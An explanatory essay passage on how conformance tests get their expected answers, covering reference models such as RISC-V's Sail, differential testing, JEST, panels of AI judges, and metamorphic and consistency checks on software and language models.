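The 2012 standard for Opus, an audio compression format, defines the format by the code of a reference decoder, which takes precedence over the accompanying text. The drawback of this approach is that correcting the code required a further standards document, *Updates to the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin and Vos, 2017). It fixed two security flaws, one of which had a catalogue number from 2013. Engineers had found some of the bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs.

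The reference decoder was correct by definition, so Valin and Vos had to judge it by something else, such as security, sound quality or the rules of the C programming language. Some of their changes altered the output enough to fail the old conformance tests, so they issued new ones. A decoder conforms if it passes either the old tests or the new ones. This protects existing products, but it also lets a decoder keep the old behaviour and still conform.

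### How RISC-V computes its expected results

RISC-V is an open instruction set, a definition of the instructions that a processor must carry out. Many companies design RISC-V processors, and the same software is supposed to run on all of them. RISC-V International, the organisation in charge, publishes a written manual and has also adopted a formal version in a language called Sail, described in its *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*. Engineers can read the Sail model as a specification or compile it into an emulator, a program that behaves like a processor. At RISC-V International's *2025-11-12 TSC Overflow Meeting* (2025), a member of the technical steering committee said that the Sail code might be more accurate than the English text in some cases.

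The conformance suite takes its expected results from this emulator. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Architectural Certification Tests* explains that a designer first describes the processor in a configuration file, because the instruction set leaves many features optional. The software selects the tests that apply, runs them on a Sail emulator with the same configuration, and builds the results into the final tests, which the designer runs on the processor. The processor must pass before its maker can list it as "RISC-V ISA Compatible". The rules in Baum and Dockser's *Architectural Compatibility Test* allow RISC-V International to substitute an older emulator, Spike, where Sail lacks a feature, or in rare cases a third one, QEMU.

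The test builders have adopted traceability, the safeguard that NIST recommends. *Certification Test Plan*, by Baum, Carlin and colleagues, describes a scheme that links tests to rules in the manual, preferably in the manual's own words. A rule might be that the ADD instruction adds two registers. The link shows that the manual calls for the test, but the expected number still comes from Sail. Anyone can check that number by hand for addition, but this is much harder for an instruction that works on a whole row of numbers under several settings.

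When a test fails and the expected value looks wrong, RISC-V International advises designers to suspect a configuration mismatch first and then a bug in the tests. The advice doesn't mention a bug in Sail as a possible cause. Yet by default the software leaves out several extensions (optional groups of instructions and features) because they are still changing or have known problems in Sail.

Correcting a mistake once is also harder than it sounds, because the manual, the Sail model and the tests all have to agree. At RISC-V International's *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025), the steering committee discussed how to track inconsistencies between Sail and the tests, and decided that whoever raises a clarification of the manual must also see to its effects on the model and the tests. Volunteers and paid staff had reduced the backlog of proposed changes to Sail from 57 to 27 during the year, but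 large features such as debugging support were still missing.

### Appeals against a flawed test

A correct processor can fail a test because of a bug in the test, the reference model or the tools that build the tests. Its designer can then seek what Baum and Dockser call a flawed-test waiver by filing a public request and demonstrating the bug. Two committees vote on the request, one responsible for the relevant part of the instruction set and the other usually the software committee, and a majority of each must approve.

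The waiver excuses one version of one design from one test case. The design passes conditionally and can move towards its listing. Once the maintainers correct or replace the test case, the waiver lapses and the design has to pass the new one. If it fails again, Baum and Dockser treat the failure as a defect in the design, which needs a different kind of waiver and a published notice. A successful appeal therefore improves the test for everyone and excuses the designer only temporarily.

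Designers can also get a waiver when the manual permits several results and the reference model produces a different one from theirs. Ideally they wouldn't need one, because Baum and colleagues require tests to accept every legal outcome where the result can vary unpredictably.

A designer can't get a waiver because the manual is ambiguous. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, and the designer followed one while Sail's programmers followed the other, the designer has to ask the committee to clarify or amend the manual, and fails the test in the meantime. Baum and Dockser want to prevent fragmentation. If the committees excused one company's reading, processors built to each reading would be on sale, and software would have to support both. The rule protects the common standard, but it can fail a designer who has done nothing wrong. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the committees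 see a disputed sentence as permitting two results or as unclear about which one it requires, because only the first qualifies for a waiver.

The designer starts at a disadvantage in any case. Baum and Dockser describe the suite as a spot check on a design that the designer has already verified, and they take a failure as a sign of a major gap in that verification or in the designer's understanding.

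### What a comparison with Spike found

In June 2026, Schlägl, Ruep and Große compared the Sail and Spike emulators on the RISC-V vector extension, whose instructions process many numbers at once (*Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector*). Their software generated one group of tests with only valid instructions and another that also included invalid ones, which a processor should refuse by raising an error called a trap. They ran each test on both emulators and compared the final state, including the registers and the number of traps. The emulators differed on 0.23% of the tests with only valid instructions and 3.73% of the tests that included invalid ones.

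| Difference | Tests that include invalid instructions | Valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sail executes an instruction that Spike refuses | 1,803 | 0 |
| Sail shuts down on an instruction that Spike refuses | 1,038 | 0 |
| Both execute the instruction but the results differ | 16 | 191 |
| Sail shuts down on an instruction that Spike accepts | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 2,868 of 76,955 | 194 of 85,338 |

The researchers confirmed two faults in Sail. In 14 cases, Sail shut down on an instruction that Spike accepts. All 14 involved the same instruction, which rearranges the elements of a vector, and Spike was right to accept it under the specification. Sail also failed to set the flag that a processor should set when a subtraction stops at zero instead of going negative.

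Some of the other differences are not errors. One pair of instructions adds up a row of floating-point numbers, and because each addition rounds its result, the total depends slightly on the order. Sail and Spike add in different orders. A test that required Sail's exact total would fail a processor that legitimately adds in another order. The researchers do not say how many of the 207 differences in results came from these sums and how many from the subtraction fault.

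The 1,803 cases in the first row are less certain. Schlägl and colleagues suspect that Sail lacks some of the rules that make an instruction invalid, partly because Spike's vector code is older and more mature. The second row supports this suspicion, since an emulator should raise a trap and never shut down. But they did not check each case against the specification, so Spike may be wrong in some. The counts are of tests, so a few missing rules could account for hundreds of cases.

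The researchers generated their own tests, so the percentages are not error rates for the official suite. But if Sail wrongly executes an invalid instruction, as in the first row, an official test built from its result would fail a processor that correctly refuses the instruction and pass one that makes the same mistake.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Only the first of those two processors gives anyone a reason to appeal, because the second passes. A waiver system therefore finds an error in the reference only if at least one tested system doesn't share it.

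An error in Sail is more likely to be exposed when there are more implementers, provided that their mistakes are independent. If each of five processors has a 60% chance of sharing a given error with Sail, the chance that all five share it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they all misread the same unclear sentence, five processors are no better than one. The chance of sharing an error also rises when designers use the reference to debug their work before the official test. Many have used Spike for debugging, so a processor later tested against Sail has in effect been checked against two references. If Sail is used for both debugging and the official test, designers may copy its mistakes long before certification. RISC-V International was planning to combine its suite with tests from other sources, including the chip company Tenstorrent, whose tests of privileged features do not rely on a reference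 model.

Even a designer whose system fails the tests may prefer to imitate the reference, because changing a design still in development can be quicker than persuading two committees.

Defenders of a single reference can reply that errors come to light over time, because the reference is public and many people use it. Once someone finds an error, RISC-V's rules also help the correction reach products that have already passed. If the tests or the reference model change, a processor must pass again within the year to keep its listing. A design that shared an error with Sail would then fail, if the new tests cover the point.

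*Test262, Inside-out* (Pennisi, 2021) gives some idea of how well public use finds errors. Test262 is the official conformance suite for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. People write its expected results from the language standard instead of computing them with one program, but every browser maker uses the suite as a single authority. Pennisi, one of its maintainers, spent a week looking for mistakes among its more than 72,000 tests. Many are labelled as applying only in JavaScript's strict mode, which forbids some risky code, or only outside it. Pennisi ran these tests in the wrong mode, where they should fail, on the engines behind Firefox, Chrome and Safari, and investigated those that didn't fail.

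Most of the mistakes were harmless, such as labels that needlessly restricted a test to one mode. At least one of these tests dated from 2012. But two could have let a faulty engine pass. One test was supposed to check that an engine rejects a forbidden assignment, but its code contained an unrelated syntax error. Safari's engine rejected the code because of that error. When Pennisi fixed it, the engine wrongly accepted the assignment. Another test checked the error message if one appeared but did not require one, so an engine that never raised the error would have passed.

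Pennisi came away more confident in Test262. Another test already covered the assignment that Safari's engine got wrong, and the suite had few problems for its size. The maintainers could fix them for everyone at once, which supports the case for a single reference. But finding them took a deliberate search, even after browser makers had used the suite daily for years. The search could find only mistakes that showed up when a test ran in the wrong mode, so it is weak evidence of how many others remained.

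Java is a harder case, because programmers have used its standard library since the 1990s. JUXT's *the jdk contradicts its own documentation* describes how a software consultancy derived 645 requirements from the documentation for ten areas of the JDK and had an AI model write programs to test them. After 17.6 billion checks, the programs had found 15 contradictions between the code and the documentation, five of which involved ordinary edge cases. A contradiction does not show whether the code or the documentation is wrong, so somebody still has to answer the question Kennke raised in 2006 for each of the 15.

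## The case for comparing several references

JUXT found its 15 contradictions by comparing two descriptions of Java, the documentation and the code. Some testers think this should be the normal way to work, because no single program, document or model deserves enough trust to be the only reference. They recommend collecting answers from several separately made sources and investigating any differences, which testers can notice without knowing the right answer.

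Suppose that two references are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 test items, and that their mistakes are independent. Both will be wrong on only two or three items. On about 95 others, exactly one will be wrong, so their answers will differ and somebody can investigate why. Investigating these differences will expose at least 95% of the first reference's mistakes, although about half of the 95 items will turn out to be mistakes in the second reference. If the second reference is a copy of the first, their answers will never differ, and the comparison will reveal none of the 50 mistakes.

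### From pseudo-oracles to competing compilers

In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed a way to test the kind of program that Weyuker called "non-testable" a year later. A second team writes another program, called a *pseudo-oracle*, to the same specification, and the tester runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs. This can reveal a disagreement, but the pseudo-oracle may be the program that is wrong.

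*N-version programming* applies the idea to a system in use. Regehr, a compiler researcher, explains in *Independence in N-Version Programming* that separate teams implement one specification N times, the versions run in parallel, and a vote chooses the output. A running system needs an answer at once, whereas a tester can stop and find out which version is wrong. The method is expensive because the buyer pays for every version. Knight and Leveson (1985) also warned, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, that any estimate of its reliability must allow for dependent errors. Language models now write extra versions cheaply, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revives the method for programs written by AI agents.

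Differential testing avoids most of the expense by comparing programs that already exist. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how a team at the computer maker DIGITAL used it on C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and the team compared what the translated programs printed. A typical test was 500 or 600 lines long, so when the results differed, other software repeatedly deleted or simplified parts of the test while preserving the difference. This could take 10,000 compilations, but it left a developer with only a few lines to read.

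Comparing several compilers exposed new bugs every day. Most were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison, so a team that had used one of those as its only reference would have stored many wrong answers as expected results.

McKeeman also saw no harm in saving a compiler's outputs as expected answers. A wrong saved answer leaves the compiler no worse than before, and if a later version's output differs from it, the developers can find out which is right, provided they don't simply trust the saved answer.

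### Two implementations before a standard

Standards bodies test a specification by comparing implementations of it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, requires at least two independent implementations that work together before it promotes a specification to a full Internet Standard. *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011) set out this criterion, and *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that would replace the 2011 rules, keeps it. Two interoperable implementations were also the usual criterion in 2001 at the W3C, which sets web standards.

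If two teams read the same document and build programs that work together, the document is probably clear enough for a third team. The IETF also requires that the specification have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with those in use. In effect, the existing programs serve as the reference for testing the text.

The rule is useful only to the extent that the implementations are independent. Two products may work together because one team tested its program against the other's until the differences disappeared, which makes their agreement weak evidence about the text. When only two implementations exist and they disagree, there is no majority to decide between them.

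### How JEST tests the specification

McKeeman compared compilers with one another, which can reveal mistakes in the compilers but not in the C standard. In *JEST*, Park, An and colleagues (2021) compared four JavaScript engines (programs that run JavaScript) and included the language's official specification, ECMAScript, in the comparison. Much of ECMAScript is written as numbered steps, in English regular enough that a tool can turn them into a working interpreter. The interpreter follows the text literally, so it reproduces the specification's mistakes.

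JEST then works as follows.

1. It builds short programs from the language's grammar.
2. It alters them to reach parts of the specification that no program has used yet. If every comparison so far involves two values of the same type, it may change "true == false" to "42 == false".
3. It runs each program on the interpreter and adds assertions that require the same final state.
4. It runs the resulting tests on the four engines: V8, GraalJS, QuickJS and Moddable XS.
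5. If few engines fail a test, JEST reports a possible bug in those engines. If most fail, it reports a possible bug in the specification.

In step 3, JEST copies whatever the reference produces, just as EvoSuite does. It differs in step 5, where a failed test can count against the reference.

One test compares the number 42 with an object that raises an error when JavaScript tries to convert it to a simple value. In the ECMAScript specification, a question mark on an operation means that any error it raises passes on to the program. The mark was mistakenly omitted from this comparison, so under a literal reading the error was discarded and the comparison returned "false". JEST therefore generated a test that required "false", and all the engines failed it because they raised the error.

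JEST produced 1,700 programs, averaging about two lines before it added assertions. The researchers repeated the generation ten times for variety and checked by hand where each fault lay. They found 44 engine bugs and 27 specification bugs, all confirmed by the engine teams and the standards committee.

| Engines that failed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine bugs | 38 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
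| Specification bugs | 0 | 0 | 10 | 17 |

The number of failures completely separates the two kinds, but six engine bugs produced two-two ties that a strict majority could not have settled.

V8's only two bugs came from the specification. Its programmers followed the text exactly and so copied its mistake about the order in which a class lists its properties. A conformance suite built from the text alone would have passed V8 on this point and wrongly failed the other three engines.

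To find the faulty passage, JEST gives each step of the specification a score:

score = n_ef − n_ep / (n_ep + n_np + 1)

Here n_ef is the number of failed tests that use the step, n_ep the number of passed tests that use it, and n_np the number of passed tests that don't. The fraction is always less than one, so the steps used in the most failed tests rank first and the passed tests only break ties. Each algorithm in the specification gets the score of its highest-scoring step. For the 64 bugs that the researchers could locate this way, the responsible algorithm ranked 3.19 on average out of 1,550, so a person who checks the report has only a handful of passages to read.

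The 27 specification bugs have only six causes, and the committee had already corrected five of them in its draft of the next edition, so JEST found only one new mistake. But among the known mistakes, the question mark had been missing for almost five years, and a misspelt variable had left "x++", the common instruction for adding one, without a defined meaning for 209 days. JEST also could not test valid programs that V8 wrongly rejects, because it used V8 to discard programs with invalid syntax.

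Ye, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Conformance Testing for JavaScript Engines via Deep Compiler Fuzzing*, used the specification only to choose awkward inputs and took the expected behaviour from the majority of ten engines. They identified 158 engine bugs, developers had verified 129 of them, and 21 of their tests were added to Test262. A suite that serves as a single authority can therefore gain from comparing engines. But a vote among engines would have missed the bug in the comparison with 42, because a vote cannot detect a departure from the specification that all the engines share.

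### Panels of models and programs that vote

AI evaluators compare references when they ask several models to judge the same response. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) built an early panel from three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge scored a response separately. For factual questions, which the judges marked "correct" or "incorrect", the majority decided. For open-ended conversation, which they scored from 1 to 5, the researchers averaged the scores because three judges often produced no clear majority.

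Cohen's kappa measures agreement with human graders, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of questions the panel scored 0.763 and the much larger GPT-4 scored 0.627, though telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. On another set Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. The panel's clearer gain was in fairness between models. On one set of harder questions, the gap between a judge's scores and the human scores varied from model to model with a standard deviation of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel.

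On the factual questions, the judges and the human graders all used the same stored answer, so the panel checked the grading but not the answer key.

The voting rule also affects which errors a panel makes. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a panel accepts a database query only if every judge accepts it. Adding a judge can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so a larger panel accepts fewer wrong queries and rejects more correct ones.

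Majority agreement among programs can also supply the expected outputs for a test. *rStar-Coder* (2025) describes a training set of programming problems, most of which a language model had invented and which had no known solutions. One model, QwQ-32B, wrote 16 programs for each. If a majority gave the same outputs on every test input, those outputs became the expected answers. The method relies on correct programs agreeing while incorrect ones fail in different ways. About 381,000 of the 1.57 million invented problems were kept, and the researchers report that 96.8% of the expected outputs were right.

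*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) starts from existing solutions and keeps the outputs on which two of them agree, provided that they agree on more than 90% of the inputs. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) has a model generate both programs and tests, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and selects one program from the group with the best score. It then uses that program to decide which tests are valid. Although this method compares many programs, it ends up relying on a single reference, whose mistakes become expected answers as they do in any suite derived from one implementation.

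The table lists these methods by how independent their references are of one another, from most to least.

| References | What they share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Products of separate organisations, together with the written specification | The text, and whatever one team copied from another | JEST |
| Programs by separate teams for one buyer | The buyer's requirements, and often similar training | N-version programming |
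| Models from different companies | Much of their training material | The panel of Verga and colleagues |
| Several programs from one model | The model | *rStar-Coder* |

Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that programs from one model are highly similar and that programs from different models are more distinct, which supports the order of the last two rows. Using models from different companies still does not guarantee independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

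### What a vote can establish

If a specification allows exactly one answer, a disagreement between references proves that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share an error. The majority can also be wrong when the references disagree. For example, if two of three leap-year programs omit the century rule, they will outvote the correct program and classify 1900 as a leap year. A tester who records only the majority answer stores a wrong answer, while one who investigates the disagreement finds the missing rule. McKeeman, who proposed ranking compilers by how often they lost such votes, therefore gave the losing developers the choice to "either fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong".

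References can sometimes disagree even when both are correct. The C standard leaves certain results to the compiler, and for some invalid operations it permits any result. When two compilers differed, McKeeman's team regenerated the test with a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if an operation broke the standard's rules. They also printed only a few digits of fractional numbers, to hide harmless rounding differences like those between Sail and Spike. For programming problems with several right answers, *HARDTESTGEN* has a language model write a function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent. That function is also a reference, and a mistake in it can hide a real disagreement or create a false one.

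Sometimes the behavior of most implementations changes what counts as correct. When a C program divides the most negative integer by −1, the quotient is too large to store, but the remainder is zero. Regehr read the 1999 standard as requiring that zero. Most compilers treated the remainder operation as undefined, so anything may happen, and the next version of the standard made it undefined. Regehr thought that when all compilers behave the same way, their behavior is probably right and the standard needs to change, because implementations define C more than its standards do.

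That is reasonable for a programming language, which is a convention among its users, but not for an answer key like RuleArena's. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check the work of AI agents, is stricter. When a stored label conflicts with a checking program's result, the researchers go back to the task's requirements, and they do not treat agreement as proof that either is correct.

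## The case for checking relations between answers

A vote among references fails when most of them share a mistake. A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the correct answers to several related questions. A tester can put those questions to a single system, without a second reference. If the answers break the rule, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. The simplest such rule is that the same question must get the same answer. PolicyGuardBench broke this rule when it gave identical records opposite labels.

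### How metamorphic testing works

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method of that name to make use of tests that a program had passed, which testers usually ignored. They assumed that the program still had a fault and used each test's input and output to build new tests that might expose it.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network nobody can practically check the answer, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of points. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest routes from A to B and from B to A must be the same length, so the tester can compare the two. In one small network, a faulty program gives a plausible distance of 34, and asking for the return journey reveals the fault. The tester can also pick a point on the route the program returned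 and check that the distance to that point and the distance onwards from it add up to the total.

Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a later review of the field, call the original question the *source input*. The tester transforms it into a *follow-up input*, runs the program on both and checks the relation. If f is the correct function and G the network, the relation for the return journey is:

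|f(G, A, B)| = |f(G, B, A)|

The bars stand for the length of the route. The tester replaces f with the program P and checks whether the equation still holds. The relation must be a *necessary* property of f, meaning every correct program satisfies it. A violation therefore proves that P is faulty, but a faulty program may also satisfy the relation.

These checks don't involve a tested system, so the builders of a suite can check their reference before they store any of its answers. The reference program for RuleArena Tax, which lacks a zero floor, would have failed such a check. Once the credits have used up the tax, further credits should change nothing. For the household with a tax of $7,102, the program calculates that $703 is owed if the credits are also $7,102, but gives a refund of $387 if they rise to $8,192. A tester who ran both cases would have seen that the answers should match,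 without working out the household's tax.

### Two relations for leap years

The calendar repeats every 400 years, so a year and the year 400 later are either both leap years or both ordinary years. The function without the century rule satisfies this relation because it wrongly classifies both 1900 and 2300 as leap years. Any function that depends only on whether the year divides by 4, 100 and 400 will pass, even if it combines those results incorrectly.

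Another relation is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. Of the 100 multiples of 4 in that span, four are century years, and only one of those is divisible by 400, which leaves 100 − 4 + 1 = 97. The faulty function counts 100, so it fails the check.

| Function | Wrong answers in 400 years | Agrees with the year 400 later | Leap years in any 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Yes | 97 |
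| Omits the century rule | 3 | Yes | 100 |
| Treats every century year as ordinary | 1 | Yes | 96 |
| Correct pattern, but one year early | 194 | Yes | 97 |

The function in the last row runs a year early, so it classifies 2023 as a leap year and 2024 as an ordinary one. It gives the wrong result for nearly half of all years but satisfies both relations, while a function with a single wrong result in 400 years breaks one of them. A relation detects only faults that violate it, no matter how many wrong results a fault causes. Checking one stored answer, that 2024 is a leap year, would expose the function in the last row.

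Somebody also has to supply the number 97. A tester who has forgotten the century rule will write 100, and the relation will then pass the faulty function and fail the correct one. Taking the number from a separate source is safer. For example, the calendar's average year of 365.2425 days implies 0.2425 × 400 = 97 leap years.

### Which relations find faults

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) reviews 119 papers, many of which compare good relations with poor ones. The usual advice is to use several relations of different kinds, and to prefer those that make the program behave very differently on the two inputs. In an experiment with 83 faulty programs, the number of faults a relation exposed correlated strongly with how much the two runs differed. The leap-year function suggests why. It treats 1900 and 2300 the same way, so it gives the same wrong answer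 for both, and comparing the answers doesn't reveal the fault.

A relation should also be *tight*, meaning hard to satisfy by chance. For the sine function, sin(x) = sin(π − x) is tight, because two wrong values will rarely be equal. A relation that only requires two values to differ is loose. In the tax example, one loose relation is that extra credits never increase what a household owes. The faulty program satisfies it, because the fault makes credits reduce the bill too much.

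Researchers disagree about whether to design relations around the program's inner workings. One early comparison recommended doing so. Mayer and Guderlei then studied six programs that compute a property of matrices, and found that relations close to the implementation exposed few faults, while the better ones came from the meaning of the calculation. Relations based on that meaning also seem safer for checking a reference, because a relation derived from the code may repeat a misunderstanding built into the code.

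Checking relations has worked well in experiments. Chen, Kuo and colleagues describe a study of six programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, exposed at least 90% of the faults that a complete oracle could detect. Segura and colleagues likewise found that fewer than ten relations were usually enough. However, most of these experiments used faults that researchers had planted. Whoever writes a relation has no reason to share these random slips, but might misread a rule in the same way the programmer did.

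Relations have also exposed real faults, about 295 of them in 36 tools by late 2015. Three were in the Siemens suite, a set of small programs that researchers had used to compare testing methods for about twenty years. Many others were in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. A team led by Le took a program and an input, deleted the statements that the program didn't execute on that input, and compiled both versions. If the two behaved differently on the input, the compiler had a bug. The team found 147 confirmed bugs this way. An earlier team, which made equivalent programs in other ways, such as replacing e × 2 with e + e, found two. Chen, Kuo and colleagues take the contrast as evidence of how much the choice of relation matters.

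### Consistency checks on AI answers

Checking relations between answers is most useful where nobody can supply the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this method to AI forecasts, chess evaluations and legal decisions. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

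Their chess tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. A search that evolved positions to maximize these differences found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

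The language models of the time were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts and measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of violations above 0.2. For the last column, they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both together |
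|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have chances that add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instructions nearly eliminated the violations they targeted but did not make GPT-4 more consistent in general. A reference that satisfies one relation may therefore break others, especially if its developers tuned it to satisfy that relation.

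In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it after the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. Even if lawyers disagree about who deserves bail, they can see that these decisions are unsound.

### A guaranteed minimum of shared error

Evaluators often have one AI model check another, and take agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used relations between answers to measure how often two models agree on something false. They gave each model pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, and had it judge each claim separately.

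*False agreement* means that both models accept the false claim. Measuring it directly requires an answer key, but part of it is visible without one. A model that accepts the false claim has either accepted both claims (call this A) or accepted the false one and rejected the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip* (F). With subscripts for the two models, the rate of false agreement is:

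FA = P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

Anyone can measure the first term by counting the pairs in which both models accepted both claims. In each of those pairs, both models must have accepted the false claim, whichever one it was. The other three terms can't be negative, so the first is a lower bound on the total. Gorbett and colleagues call this bound the *consistency floor*. The bound holds even if the two models' errors are closely related, whereas many methods that estimate error rates from agreement assume they aren't.

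Their example has 100 pairs, each with a true claim and a false one. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, and an auditor can certify those six percentage points without an answer key. The auditor can't distinguish the other four from agreement on the truth.

No method can raise the floor using only the models' verdicts. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are both right or both wrong depending on whether "larger" is true, but their verdicts are the same either way. For the same reason, the only guaranteed upper bound is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. If that happened in 90 of the 100 pairs, the verdicts would fit any rate of false agreement from 6% to 90%.

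### What the floor caught in fifteen models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured each model's verdict on a claim by the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. They also measured it with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they trained to tell true claims from false ones by the model's internal activations.

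Four datasets had suitable pairs of claims. Geometry of Truth has short factual statements, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, RTE has questions about whether one text follows from another, and IMDB has film reviews to label as positive or negative. The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor detected.

| How the researchers read the verdicts | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
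|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text answers, adjusted for a bias towards "Yes" | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes trained on one claim from each pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The figures in the top row are high partly because the models tend to answer "Yes", which makes them accept both claims. The second row uses a higher acceptance threshold, set so that the text answers accept as many claims as the probes do. At that threshold, the floor missed more than half of the false agreement on every dataset except the simplest.

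Training a probe on both claims makes its answers consistent, so when it is wrong it tends to flip the pair. On BoolQ, both probes had flipped the pair in 73% of the false agreements, and the floor caught only 5%. The check is therefore weakest on references trained this way, which a careful builder would prefer.

With the adjusted text answers, the claim that both models in the median pair accepted was false in 8% to 37% of cases across BoolQ, RTE and IMDB. The floor alone was enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false.

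### Pairing models from different families

A common precaution is to pick the second model from a different family, in the hope that it will make different mistakes. False agreement depends on how often each model errs as well as on how closely their errors coincide:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using two kinds of probe. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the logistic probe uses logistic regression.

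| Probe | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families reduced the correlation but hardly changed the rate of false agreement. The formula shows how this can happen. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family accepts 25% of false claims, the rate rises again to 9.5%.

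Two of the five families had only one model each, which affected the comparison because those models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, mixing families still reduced false agreement by about one point, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

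Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different companies. An evaluator who wants two references would do better to measure how often the two models share errors on a labelled sample than to rely on their having different makers.

### Mistakes that leave no contradiction

The main weakness of every relation is that a wrong reference can still satisfy it. The leap-year function that runs a year early satisfies both relations, and two models that flip the same pair of claims give answers that are consistent within each model and between the two.

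In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how common such mistakes are. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase gets the same answer". The questions came from datasets with human labels, so the researchers could also check whether the model had answered the source question correctly.

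| | Answer to the source question right | Answer to the source question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation broken | about 11% | about 10% |

The relations were broken in only about 10 of every 37 tests where the source answer was wrong. The proportion ranged from about an eighth in question answering to a third in a task about relationships between people and things. Each test used a single relation, so using several would catch more errors. Cho and colleagues think the other errors go undetected because a model that gets a question wrong often gets the transformed question wrong in a similar way. But the 11% in the bottom left include faults that the labels alone would have missed, because the model answered the original question correctly but the transformed one incorrectly.

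A model's confidence can help find consistent mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes had accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe had come to rejecting them. Among the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both had accepted. A person with limited time could review the least certain claims first, but most of them would be true.

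### When the relation is wrong

Cho and colleagues also inspected more than 900 violations by hand, and only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the question too much or too little. Under one relation, a spelling mistake shouldn't affect the answer, but the software had turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a model could reasonably fail to understand. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Repeating the tests doesn't filter out the false alarms. Of those caused by a bad transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

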